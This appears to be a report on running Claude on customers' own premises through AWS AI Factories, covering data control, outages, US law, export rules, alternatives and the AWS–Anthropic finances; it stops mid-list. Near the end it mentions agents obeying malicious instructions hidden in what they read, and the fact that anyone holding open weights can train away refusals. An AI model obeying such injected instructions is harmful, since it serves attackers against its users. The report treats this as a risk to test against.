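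Customers can add their own checks with Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS tool for filtering prompts and answers. On November 29, AWS announced a limited preview of a version that considers earlier parts of a conversation, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). When an AI agent is about to use a tool, the application can stop it, ask the user to confirm, or log the event. This could help a bank control its own staff and agents, if AWS offers it on site. It helps Anthropic less, because the customer decides whether to turn it on.

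Contract terms still apply, and AWS can suspend a customer that breaks them, but it first has to learn of the violation. Without reading any text, AWS might notice that an account's use had suddenly increased tenfold at night, or that a filter had blocked the same user 400 times. Such figures would be useful against stolen logins, but little help against a patient user who asked for one harmful thing in a normal-looking conversation.

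The Register prefers a technical barrier to a promise not to store data, which makes sense for a customer worried about its secrets. But a promise can make misuse easier to investigate, because a company that has promised not to keep prompts can agree on an exception with the customer when something looks wrong. If the barrier works as AWS describes, the company's staff can't read any prompts, so an investigation would depend on the customer's own logs and willingness to share them.

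This is probably acceptable for most banks and law firms, which already monitor their employees for fraud and leaks and don't want to help a hacker who has stolen a login. The safeguard is weaker when the customer itself misuses Claude. If a government agency used an AI Factory for surveillance that Anthropic forbids, a system modeled on EFS would send the warnings to that agency. Anthropic could require each site to report the number and type of serious warnings, without any of the text, but neither Anthropic nor AWS has announced such a rule.

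## How much control does the customer gain?

The customer gains a lot of control over where its data is, and fairly good protection against AWS and Anthropic reading it. It can switch Claude off at any time, but it has very little control over whether Claude keeps running, because that depends on both companies and, indirectly, the US government.

### Three meanings of sovereignty

People use "sovereignty" for at least three things: where machines process the data, who can read it, and who can keep the system running or stop it. On its security blog, AWS puts the first two under "data sovereignty" and calls the third "operational sovereignty", which includes resilience, survivability and independence.

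An AI Factory gives the customer the most control over where its data goes. If the customer sets up its applications carefully, prompts and answers stay in its building, and mainly management data leaves.

The offering gives customers more control over who can read their data than most cloud alternatives do, though much of the evidence comes from AWS. KBY Technologies points out that a claim in an announcement is not a contract term, and it would want each privacy promise in the service terms before a customer relies on it in a risk assessment.

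Customers gain the least control over operation, because AWS's FAQ says only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure and services. This leaves customers in control of accounts, permissions and settings. Yet the same FAQ calls AI Factories "sovereign by design" and says they give customers control over how their AI workloads are "secured and operated".

Cornelißen writes that customers now have the system on their own premises, but AWS and Anthropic still control it. He thinks a customer can now say much more clearly whether the provider sees its data, but still can't say that it could carry on if the provider no longer wanted to serve it or was no longer allowed to. This seems right, although the customer can negotiate some of the conditions.

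### What the customer can negotiate

AWS offers to work with customers on nationality or security clearance requirements for "local personnel". That term clearly covers a technician who comes to replace a network card, but it may not cover an engineer abroad who manages the same servers remotely. A government that wants only its own citizens to run the system should ask for a rule that includes remote staff.

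AWS has a fuller solution for Dedicated Local Zones, a similar product without the large AI systems. A customer can connect one to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud whose first Region is in Germany. Local personnel then handle day-to-day operations, including data center access and technical support. AWS designed this cloud to keep working if it loses contact with the rest of AWS. European customers should ask whether an AI Factory can use it as the parent Region, and whether Claude would be available there. Amazon would still own the business, so it would remain within reach of US law.

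Customers can also negotiate programs for monitoring and auditing access to their data. KBY Technologies suggests asking which AWS staff can reach the system remotely, and how AWS logs each access and shows it to the customer. A bank that wants to check on AWS would need to be able to read the log itself.

The bank's strongest technical control is the option to keep its encryption keys outside the AWS cloud and refuse to supply them. Storage that is already in use may stay readable until the machine disconnects from it or restarts, but after that AWS can't open it.

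This lets the bank stop the system but doesn't help keep it running. In Dedicated Local Zones, AWS by default manages keys through its service in the parent Region, and an external key store also works through that service. If AI Factories use the same design, a bank that keeps its keys on site could still be unable to open its encrypted storage while the link to the Region is down.

### If the link to the parent Region fails

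AWS has not publicly said what would happen to Claude if an AI Factory lost its connection to the parent Region. In its AI Factories FAQ, AWS neither promises nor rules out that the system would keep working.

Amazon said at the 2025 launch that AI Factories were built for government work up to the Top Secret level, but that doesn't establish whether they can run without an AWS Region. AWS has separate Top Secret Regions with no connection to the public internet, and an AI Factory could depend on one of these.

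AWS is much clearer about Outposts, stating that the racks "are not designed for disconnected operations". If the link to AWS fails, virtual servers that are already running continue, and people in the building can still use them. Until the link is back, the customer can't start, stop or add servers, and the storage system can't restore its spare copies after a hardware failure, so the risk of losing data grows with time. The rack keeps performance figures and logs for up to seven days and may lose them after that.

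AWS warns in its reliability guidance that local workloads may also stop working if they rely on services in the Region. It offers a way to keep Kubernetes, a system for managing applications, running on an Outpost during an outage. But it describes this as protection against "temporary, unplanned network disconnects" and says Outposts remains a fully connected product.

If AI Factories work like Outposts, Claude would probably keep answering for a while, because the weights would already be in the chips' memory. Logins might fail first. AWS usually gives applications temporary credentials, which often expire after an hour and rarely last longer than 12 hours. If the site needs the Region to renew them, the bank's loan assistant could stop working the same day, even if the chips were fine.

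A long separation would be harder to survive because hardware breaks. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia chips, and attributed 58.7 percent of them to problems with the chips. That is about 246 problems, or roughly one a year for every ten chips:

246 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.10.

At the same rate, one of the 72-chip systems from earlier would have a problem about every seven weeks. A restart fixes many of these problems, but restarting a server may require the parent Region. Training is harder on chips than answering prompts, so the real rate could be lower. It still seems unlikely that an AI Factory could run for a year without help from AWS.

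AWS recommends that Outposts customers regularly test what happens when the link fails. An AI Factory customer could require such a test before accepting the installation, and would learn more from an hour without the link than from AWS's public documents.

### When the contract ends

AWS has not published how long an AI Factory contract lasts, who owns the equipment or what happens when the customer leaves. Outposts again gives some idea of what to expect. Outposts customers sign up for one, three or five years, then either renew or return the racks. If they don't tell AWS which they've chosen, the contract continues month to month.

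Before an Outposts rack leaves the building, AWS removes its Nitro Security Key, and nobody can then read what is left on the drives. This is good for confidentiality, but the customer has to copy everything it needs before then. At 10 gigabits per second, copying two petabytes would take

16,000,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

A customer that left would keep its building, power supply and cooling, which are valuable because they take so long to build. It would also keep its data, its applications and any models it had trained itself. It almost certainly wouldn't have Claude or working AI chips, so its applications would need a different model and somewhere to run it.

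A private contract may also require payment for the full term. At the earlier estimate of $700,000 a year for one large system, a customer that left a five-year contract after two years could owe $2.1 million for the hardware alone. The EU's Data Act may help European customers, since it gives cloud customers rights when they switch providers. But it makes exceptions for custom-built services, and AWS might argue that an AI Factory is one. Banks in the EU also need a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, so they would have to settle these questions before signing.

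### What US authorities can demand

AWS and Anthropic are American companies, and US courts can order them to hand over data even when it is stored in another country. The best-known law on this is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach them, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the act while the case was before the Supreme Court. It requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

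AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* says that US investigators need a warrant to obtain the content of files and messages. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that a crime has occurred and that the evidence is in a specific place, such as an email account. AWS says it tries to send investigators to the customer instead, notifies the customer when the law allows, and challenges requests that are too broad or conflict with the law. It also says that it can respond only where it is technically able to, and that the CLOUD Act created no new power to make companies decrypt data.

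AWS says that, as of June 2025, it had not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the US since it began reporting this figure in 2020. This is a good record, but it covers only content. Investigators can often get other information, such as account details and times of use, without a warrant. The record also doesn't cover data stored inside the US, which would include anything a foreign customer sent to an American parent Region.

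AWS mentions the right to challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws. The CLOUD Act's procedure for such challenges applies only to countries that have an agreement with the US, and the United Kingdom and Australia were the first two. Companies can still raise conflicts with other countries' laws, but they must rely on older and less certain court doctrine.

In an AI Factory, much depends on whether AWS has anything to hand over. AWS doesn't routinely store prompts to Opus, so it might have nothing to give investigators who arrived the next day. If the bank had turned on full logging to a service in the Region, AWS would have a copy, but its ability to read that copy would depend on the encryption keys. Prompts to Fable would be more exposed if AWS also kept them on site for 30 days.

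It is less clear whether a court could make AWS create access it doesn't have today. AWS writes and signs the updates for Nitro and Bedrock, so it might be able to produce one that copies a customer's prompts. In 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. AWS could make arguments similar to Apple's. If a customer could check attestation results itself, it might also notice the altered software.

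Cornelißen calls the reach of the CLOUD Act here a legal question that AWS and Anthropic don't answer in their announcements. European authorities and legal experts have raised several related objections:

- In 2019, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a CLOUD Act order alone is generally not a valid reason under EU law to give personal data to the US. A provider could therefore have to break either US or EU law.
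- Legal scholars at the University of Cologne, in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry that became public in 2025, found that control over the data matters more than its location. They also warned that a provider that locks itself out of customers' data could face penalties in US proceedings.
- In November 2025, Switzerland's data protection commissioners said public bodies should put particularly sensitive data in international cloud software only if they encrypt it themselves and the provider has no access to the key.

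An AI Factory can't fully meet the Swiss condition, because Claude has to read the text on a machine that AWS runs. AWS would reply that its staff can't see inside that machine. If Nitro works as described, it protects the data much better than an ordinary cloud provider that holds readable data. But the customer would rely on a technical barrier that AWS maintains and could come under legal pressure to change.

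The CLOUD Act also concerns criminal investigations, while many Europeans worry more about intelligence agencies. In 2020, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers, partly because US surveillance law allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. AWS's figures on warrants therefore don't cover all the surveillance that a foreign ministry or a defense company might worry about.

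### Export rules

The US government can also restrict exports of the chips and of Claude. It already required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended that requirement to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia. The extension did not cover Turkey or Brazil, the home countries of Amazon's three named customers. The government has changed the chip rules repeatedly, so a customer should ask AWS to confirm in writing whether its site needs a license.

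Amazon's own chips don't avoid these controls. The 2023 rule measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Trainium3 performs about 2,520 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers:

2,520 × 8 = 20,160.

Trainium3 is at more than four times the main threshold of 4,800. US approval can cover far fewer chips than a customer plans to use. In November 2025, the US approved sales to the Saudi company HUMAIN of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, less than a quarter of the 150,000 planned for its site with AWS.

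US export rules still apply after the chips arrive. The owner may need permission to move them to another country or give them to someone else, and AWS may need a license for replacements. The US also restricts who may use American AI chips abroad, mainly to keep them from Chinese companies. A trusted community should therefore check who owns any organization it wants to admit.

The rules on model weights are less settled. In January 2025, the US announced its first general export controls on them, covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the rule.

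The government can stop a single model without a general rule, as the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. It can also write to a single company and require a license for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Amazon is openly offering Claude to customers in Turkey and Brazil, so it presumably needs no license for models such as Opus there or expects to get one. AWS's FAQ on AI Factories does not mention export licenses.

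### A bank in a dispute with Washington

Suppose a Turkish bank runs Claude in its own data center in Istanbul and uses it to summarize credit files. The parent Region is Milan, the Region to which AWS connects newer Outposts racks in Turkey. Then Turkey and the US fall into a serious dispute.

The US imposed sanctions on Turkey's defense procurement agency in 2020 and on a Brazilian Supreme Court judge in 2025. Neither measure cut either country's banks off from American technology, although Brazilian banks had to work out whether they could keep serving the judge. Most disputes would probably leave the AI Factory running.

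A US investigation of the bank's customers would be a more likely problem. The US can subpoena a foreign bank directly if it has an account with a US bank, which most large banks need for dollar payments. The subpoena can cover records of any account at the foreign bank. Running Claude on site keeps the prompts in Istanbul, and AWS may have no copy, but this gives no protection against such a subpoena because the investigators would ask the bank for its own files.

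Next, suppose the US government stops exports of new AI models and chips to Turkey. The installed version of Claude might keep working, but the bank would get no newer versions, and AWS might be unable to replace broken chips. The bank would also need AWS to be willing and allowed to keep supporting the old version. If the order also covered the installed model, AWS could block that model remotely. The bank could still run open-weight models on the same equipment, as long as AWS was allowed to operate it.

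Sanctions on the bank itself would be far worse. AWS and Anthropic would normally have to stop serving it, perhaps after a short wind-down period. The servers would still be in Istanbul, and the bank's guards could refuse to let anyone remove them. But the bank's engineers can't log in to Nitro's management system, don't have the keys to Claude's weights and aren't permitted to restart the service. The bank therefore couldn't use Claude even if a Turkish court awarded it the hardware.

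Turkey's banking regulator might instead order the bank to disconnect from Milan because it no longer trusted a link to an American company. The bank could do this within minutes, but as far as anyone knows, Claude might then stop working within hours.

At every stage, the bank keeps its building and any data it has stored on its own systems. It can refuse entry to AWS's staff, withdraw its keys or turn off the power, but it can't make AWS repair a server or Anthropic supply a model.

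Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, went bankrupt in April 2022, within weeks of US sanctions, largely because suppliers and other banks stopped working with it. A sanctioned Turkish bank would probably suffer more from losing dollar payments than from losing Claude. But losing Claude would do less harm if the bank's loan officers could still summarize credit files without it, and the bank can test this in advance by turning Claude off for a day.

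## What other ways are there to run a strong model on site?

The closest alternative to running Claude in an AI Factory is running Google's Gemini, which customers can host in their own data centers with no outside connection. AWS also offers OpenAI models in AI Factories, but it hasn't published which ones or on what terms. An organization that wants to be independent of its supplier needs a model whose weights it can keep, which usually means a weaker model and a lot more work.

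### OpenAI models in the same AI Factory

A customer with an AI Factory may be able to use both Claude and OpenAI's models, because AWS lists both on its product page. In *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center*, a report for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) also writes that OpenAI's models are available in the same way.

AWS doesn't say which OpenAI models it means. It could mean only gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that Bedrock has offered since. But Business Quarter describes the on-site models from both developers as proprietary, which suggests that AWS means the closed ones too. The strongest candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon already offers in the cloud through Bedrock. Business Quarter also says that availability will vary by geography.

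OpenAI (2026) announced its own expanded partnership with AWS on December 1. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026), lists cybersecurity models, up to $25 million in credits and joint engineering teams, but does not mention AI Factories. A customer that wants a particular OpenAI model on site should therefore make sure the contract names that model.

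A bank with access to both developers' models could switch its loan assistant to an OpenAI model on the same chips if Anthropic had to withdraw a model suddenly, as it did with Fable 5 in June. The bank would have to test the assistant with both models beforehand. A second model wouldn't help if AWS had to stop serving the bank, since AWS operates the equipment for both.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

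Google offered its leading models on customers' premises 15 months before Claude came to AWS AI Factories. Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's own data center. Shirodkar (2025), who ran that business at Google, announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini. Google made Gemini generally available there on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The release included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time. So Wheatley is wrong to write that the most advanced models had run only in the cloud until Claude's arrival in AI Factories.

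The general release covered only the air-gapped version, which has no connection to the internet or to Google. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as Google-engineered hardware and software that runs entirely inside the customer's perimeter. Google, a partner or the customer can operate it.

The biggest difference from an AI Factory is that Google's system has no outside connection, so logs can't leave the building and Google can't block a model remotely. A government also doesn't have to plan for losing the connection. It still depends on Google for spare parts, security fixes and new models, so a long dispute with the US would eventually hurt it, though probably not immediately.

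Isolation makes updates harder. Somebody has to carry each update into an air-gapped building or pass it through a carefully controlled connection, even though Google advertises "zero-touch" updates for Gemini on site. Customers may therefore run an older Gemini than cloud users do. Google is still developing the on-site version, and in October 2026 it added a search tool that lets defense and intelligence staff ask questions about local text, audio and video (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*).

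The other version, "connected", keeps a link to Google, which manages it. It is closer to an AI Factory, but sources differ on whose hardware it uses. Sambi (2026) writes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that it runs on "your own hardware", while Google Cloud describes "Google-managed hardware". Both can be right if the customer buys the machines and Google manages them. Shirodkar said customers could buy the necessary Nvidia systems from Google or another seller.

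Gemini on the connected version has been slower to mature. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) date its public preview to September 3, 2025, and list several problems, including model installations that sometimes failed and application login keys that expired after 14 days. In April 2026, Sambi still described the latest Gemini Flash models as a preview there. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a customer that wants the strongest Gemini should ask which model it would get.

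Google has published a little more than AWS about how it protects model weights on site. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* includes a tutorial on protecting weights and prompts with encrypted virtual machines and Intel's SGX attestation. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the server defeated SGX and other security features, so Google also has reason to care about the customer's physical security.

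Google's product may suit smaller customers better. Shirodkar wrote that Google Distributed Cloud scales from a single server to hundreds of racks, whereas AWS hasn't published a minimum size for an AI Factory. Gemini needs a powerful server, but one server is far easier to house than a 135-kilowatt rack.

Customers that can accept a building run by a local company may get another option from Google. In November 2026, Google announced that it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a separate cloud that local partners operate. The partner can keep the cloud running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can refuse updates, according to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. Twelve months is plausible partly because the partner's own technicians run the system, which an AI Factory customer's technicians may not do. Google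 has given no launch date for Gemini there, and deployments in France will need separate approval.

### Microsoft's on-site options

Microsoft lets customers run AI models on site, but the models it had announced for this by early 2026 were open-weight. Its main product for this is Azure Local, a version of its cloud software that runs on servers customers buy from companies such as Dell, HPE and Lenovo. The customer or a partner operates the servers, and Azure Local can work with no connection to Microsoft. In February 2026, Microsoft said Foundry Local, its software for running models on customers' own machines, would support large models on these disconnected systems.

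This gives customers familiar tools and support when the software fails. It doesn't give them GPT or Claude, which Microsoft offers through its cloud. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an air-gapped system for US intelligence agencies in 2024, but that system was an isolated part of Microsoft's own cloud. Existing customers could ask whether Microsoft has since added any closed models to Azure Local.

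OpenAI and Microsoft have made at least one exception. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. This shows that OpenAI will install a closed model in a building it doesn't control if it trusts the customer enough, though a Turkish bank couldn't expect the same treatment.

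### Developers that license their weights

Some developers let paying customers run a commercial model themselves. The two best known are Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada.

When Mistral released Medium 3 in May 2025, it kept the weights private but said companies could host the model themselves on as few as four GPUs. Cohere publishes the weights of several models for research and requires a license for commercial use. It also installs its models on customers' premises, including air-gapped ones. Its Command A model, from March 2025, needs only two GPUs.

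These companies accept the risk of leaks that Anthropic avoids, and rely mainly on the contract to prevent them. They have less to lose than Anthropic because their models are less valuable to a thief. Mistral itself said Medium 3 reached at least 90 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's performance on a range of benchmarks, when Sonnet 3.7 was just over two months old.

A license gives the customer much more practical control than an AI Factory does. A bank with Mistral's weights on its own servers could keep using them during a dispute, although it might be breaking the contract once the license ran out. Both companies are also based outside the US, though the customer would almost certainly still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for GPUs.

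### Open-weight models on the customer's own hardware

Cornelißen argues that an organization needs open models if it is serious about being able to carry on without its provider. Once it has downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them or switch them off remotely. Сизов reports that companies increasingly use open models because they don't have to trust an AI lab with their data.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, so the two can be compared directly. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro solved 80.6 percent, and Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 solved 87.6 percent. V4 Pro therefore failed on 97 problems, about one and a half times as many as the 62 that Opus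 4.7 failed on.

Each company ran the test with its own setup, and some of the problems may have been in the models' training data. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave a less favorable assessment of DeepSeek, judging V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and Chinese labs also release new versions every few months, so a buyer should compare the current models on its own work. A model from eight months ago might be adequate for summarizing a credit file, but small differences add up when a coding agent works alone for hours.

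Some banks and governments won't use a Chinese model, even on machines that send nothing to China. They worry about political bias, hidden weaknesses or what their regulator will think. Amazon's new model, Ergo, may appeal to them. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) connects its release to fears of a global crackdown on such models. Customers would want to compare Ergo with the Chinese models before choosing it because it is American.

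The equipment for one large open model is expensive but manageable. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and DeepSeek stores most of them in half a byte each:

1,600,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 800 gigabytes.

This fits easily on the eight-chip B300 server from the earlier example, which costs around $500,000. The server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, about a tenth as much as the 72-chip system. A careful customer would buy two so that the service keeps running when one breaks. The setup also needs storage, fast networking and cooling.

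Staff can easily cost more than the hardware. Wheatley points out that a company running AI on site needs qualified engineers to set everything up and keep it working. They have to install the inference software, fix security flaws, replace broken parts and test each new model. If the service must work day and night, a single post takes more than four people:

168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 4.2.

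With holidays and illness, that means at least five engineers. At $200,000 each, including taxes and benefits, five cost $1 million a year. The cost of two servers, spread over five years, is $200,000 a year. A company that needs the model only in office hours might manage with two or three engineers, especially if they already run its other servers.

The customer also has to provide its own protection against misuse, because open weights come without a service like Anthropic's classifiers, and anyone with access to the weights can train away the model's refusals. In 2025, the same US government center found that agents built on an older DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A bank that lets an agent read customers' emails would have to test for this weakness itself.

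Customers that don't want to do this alone can buy help. TechTarget lists Oracle, HPE, Lenovo, Broadcom, IBM's Red Hat and Dell among the companies with products similar to AI Factories. Some will also operate the equipment. An AI Factory can run open-weight models too, but the customer would then depend on AWS.

Small organizations can start with a much smaller model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a regional hospital could use it to summarize patient records without building anything like an AI Factory. It is much less capable than Claude, and the hospital would need to check its summaries carefully.

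### Keeping the agent on site and the model in the cloud

Some organizations can let the model run elsewhere as long as an agent's tools and data stay on their own network. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic introduced such an option in November 2026, when it let customers run Claude Managed Agents on their own network with a model they choose. This option is separate from the Bedrock version announced in December.

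An agent consists of a model and the software around it. The model decides what to do next, and the software carries it out, for example by searching a database or opening a file. Suppose a law firm asks its agent to find every contract with an unusual termination clause:

1. The agent's software sends the request to Claude in the cloud, with a list of the available tools.
2. Claude replies with an instruction to search the archive for certain words.
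3. The software runs the search on the firm's own servers.
4. It sends the passages it found to Claude, which reads them and either asks for another search or writes the answer.

The archive stays on site, and only the passages that the agent sends to Claude go to the cloud. If the archive holds 100,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, and the agent sends 20 passages of 500 tokens each, then 10,000 of the 500 million tokens go to the cloud, or 0.002 percent. The firm also keeps the passwords to its systems and can log or block each search.

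But these passages matter most. If the firm's client has forbidden it to send any part of a contract outside, sending even one passage would break the agreement. Software on site can replace names and account numbers with codes before sending the text, but a merger may be easy to recognize without the names. This setup therefore works best where the rules limit bulk transfers or direct access to systems, and works badly where they forbid any outside processing.

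If customers can connect the agent to an open-weight model on their own servers, or to Claude in their AI Factory, the passages could stay on site too.

### The options compared

| Option | Who operates it | Who holds the weights | Can it run disconnected? | Model strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in an AI Factory | AWS | AWS, on site; control of the keys is not public | No such mode announced | Among the strongest |
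| OpenAI models in an AI Factory | AWS | Probably AWS, on site | No such mode announced | Among the strongest, if GPT-6 Astra is included |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google, a partner or the customer | Google, in a copy on site | Yes | Strong, but may be older than the cloud version |
| Gemini, connected | Google | Google, in a copy on site | No, needs a link to Google | Strong; newest Flash models in preview in April 2026 |
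| Microsoft's Azure Local | Customer or a partner | Customer | Yes | Depends on the open-weight model |
| Licensed models from Mistral or Cohere | Customer or a partner | Customer, under a license | Yes | Below the leading closed models |
| Open-weight model on own hardware | Customer | Customer | Yes | About eight months behind in May 2026 |
| Agent on site, model in the cloud | Customer runs the agent, a provider runs the model | Developer or cloud company | No | Among the strongest |

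### Which customers each option suits

Claude in an AI Factory makes most sense for a large organization that already uses AWS, must process data on site and wants one of the best models without hiring a team to run it. Akbank fits this description if its regulator accepts the link to a foreign Region. OpenAI's models would suit the same customers, and the choice may depend on which models their developers already use.

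A defense ministry or an intelligence agency has a better reason to choose air-gapped Gemini, since AWS hasn't announced a version of Claude that runs disconnected. European public bodies that want a local operator but don't need the machines in their own building could wait for Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, if they can accept not having a release date.

Mistral and Cohere are reasonable choices for a company that wants to hold the weights but have a supplier that is accountable for them. Open-weight models suit organizations with good engineers, and those that could not tolerate a foreign company or government switching off their AI. Azure Local is an easier way to run the same models for a company whose staff already know Microsoft's tools. A law firm with strict but not absolute rules might be satisfied with a local agent and a cloud model, which it could set up without buying GPUs.

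Large customers can also combine these options. A bank could use Claude in its AI Factory for everyday work and keep an open-weight model as a backup on a server that its own staff control. The server would cost around $500,000, which is little for a bank that can't stop processing loans. The backup would only have to be good enough to summarize credit files until the bank found something better, but the bank would have to keep it updated and test it occasionally.

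## What does the offering show about AWS and Anthropic?

AWS and Anthropic rely heavily on each other, but each also does a lot of business with the other's competitors. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by 2036. With AI Factories, Anthropic is also letting AWS put Claude's model weights in buildings that neither company owns. AWS is the first provider to offer Claude this way, but no public information suggests that the arrangement is exclusive.

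### Investment and spending

Amazon started investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in $8 billion before April 2026. That month Anthropic announced another $5 billion from Amazon, with up to $20 billion more to follow. In return, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Both sums have since grown. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 30 and could invest another $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on the two companies' financial filings. Anthropic's minimum spending on AWS is now $110 billion from May 2026 through April 2036. Knight's SiliconANGLE article *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent* (2026) gives "$110 billion-plus" in its summary but the older "more than $100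 billion" in its text. The higher figure is better because it comes from the S-1, the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

Some of Amazon's investment returns to it as cloud spending. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission on such partnerships found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. But even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that would cover only 30 percent of the $110 billion, and Anthropic would have to get the rest from sales and other investors.

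Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year. AWS had sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). At that rate, AWS would sell about $184 billion a year, and Anthropic's commitment would be 6 percent of that.

Anthropic will probably spend much more than the minimum if it uses the capacity. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Five gigawatts at that price would cost

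5 × $13.3 billion ≈ $67 billion a year.

Amazon's own chips are cheaper than the Nvidia chips Oracle uses, but not six times cheaper. So either Anthropic expects to use the full 5 gigawatts for only a small part of the decade, or it will end up paying far more than $110 billion.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, based on a company valuation of $380 billion, which implies that Amazon held roughly a fifth. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). New investors have diluted Amazon's share, but even 15 percent would be worth $225 billion.

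Amazon has less power over Anthropic than the size of its stake suggests. Fortune describes the stake as nonvoting stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, so Amazon couldn't have used shareholder votes to get Claude into AI Factories.

Anthropic also needs Amazon's cash less than it used to. It had $131 billion on hand before going public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) and raised another $81.3 billion in the share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The $15 billion Amazon can still invest is small by comparison. Amazon's computing capacity is harder to replace than its cash. In April, Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude and expected to have nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year.

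### Four routes to Claude through AWS

AWS customers can now get Claude in four ways, which differ mainly in who operates the service and who is the "data processor", the legal term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf.

| Route | Who operates it | Where Claude runs | Who processes the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock in the cloud | AWS | AWS Regions | AWS | Available |
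| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's systems, which may be outside AWS | Anthropic for prompts and answers | Available since May 2026 |
| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS Regions | Probably AWS, as with Bedrock | Preview since December 2026 |
| AWS AI Factories | AWS | The customer's data center | Probably AWS, on site | Announced in December 2026 |

Claude Platform on AWS is the route least tied to AWS's data centers. AWS warns that data "may not reside in AWS" and that Anthropic may process requests in its own primary cloud. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* lists only two choices for where inference happens, global and the United States. Akbank could use this route for public information but couldn't keep prompts in Turkey or Europe.

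The two companies describe their legal roles on this platform differently. AWS calls both of them "independent data processors", while Anthropic says it is the processor for the model's inputs and outputs. Both descriptions can be right if AWS processes only account and billing data. Both companies' terms apply, so a customer's lawyers should still read both.

In exchange, Claude Platform customers get new models and features the day Anthropic releases them, and their spending counts toward any existing commitment to AWS. A software startup with no confidential data might well prefer this to Bedrock. A bank would usually choose Bedrock, where AWS keeps the data in its own systems, and would consider an AI Factory only if those systems were still too far away.

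Companies that move Claude on site may therefore lose some features, because AI Factory customers get what Bedrock offers, which doesn't include everything on Anthropic's own platform. A company that has built software around Anthropic's newest tools should check that Bedrock has them before it plans to move that software on site.

### Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock

Amazon announced this service together with Claude in AI Factories, but it runs in AWS's cloud. Anthropic built the agent software and tuned it for Claude, and AWS operates it, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese summary of AWS's notice.

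The service is for long tasks that an agent can plan and carry out largely by itself. AWS's examples include updating old software, responding to security incidents and collecting evidence for an audit. The last might work like this at a bank:

1. An employee asks the agent to show that only authorized staff changed the bank's payment systems last year.
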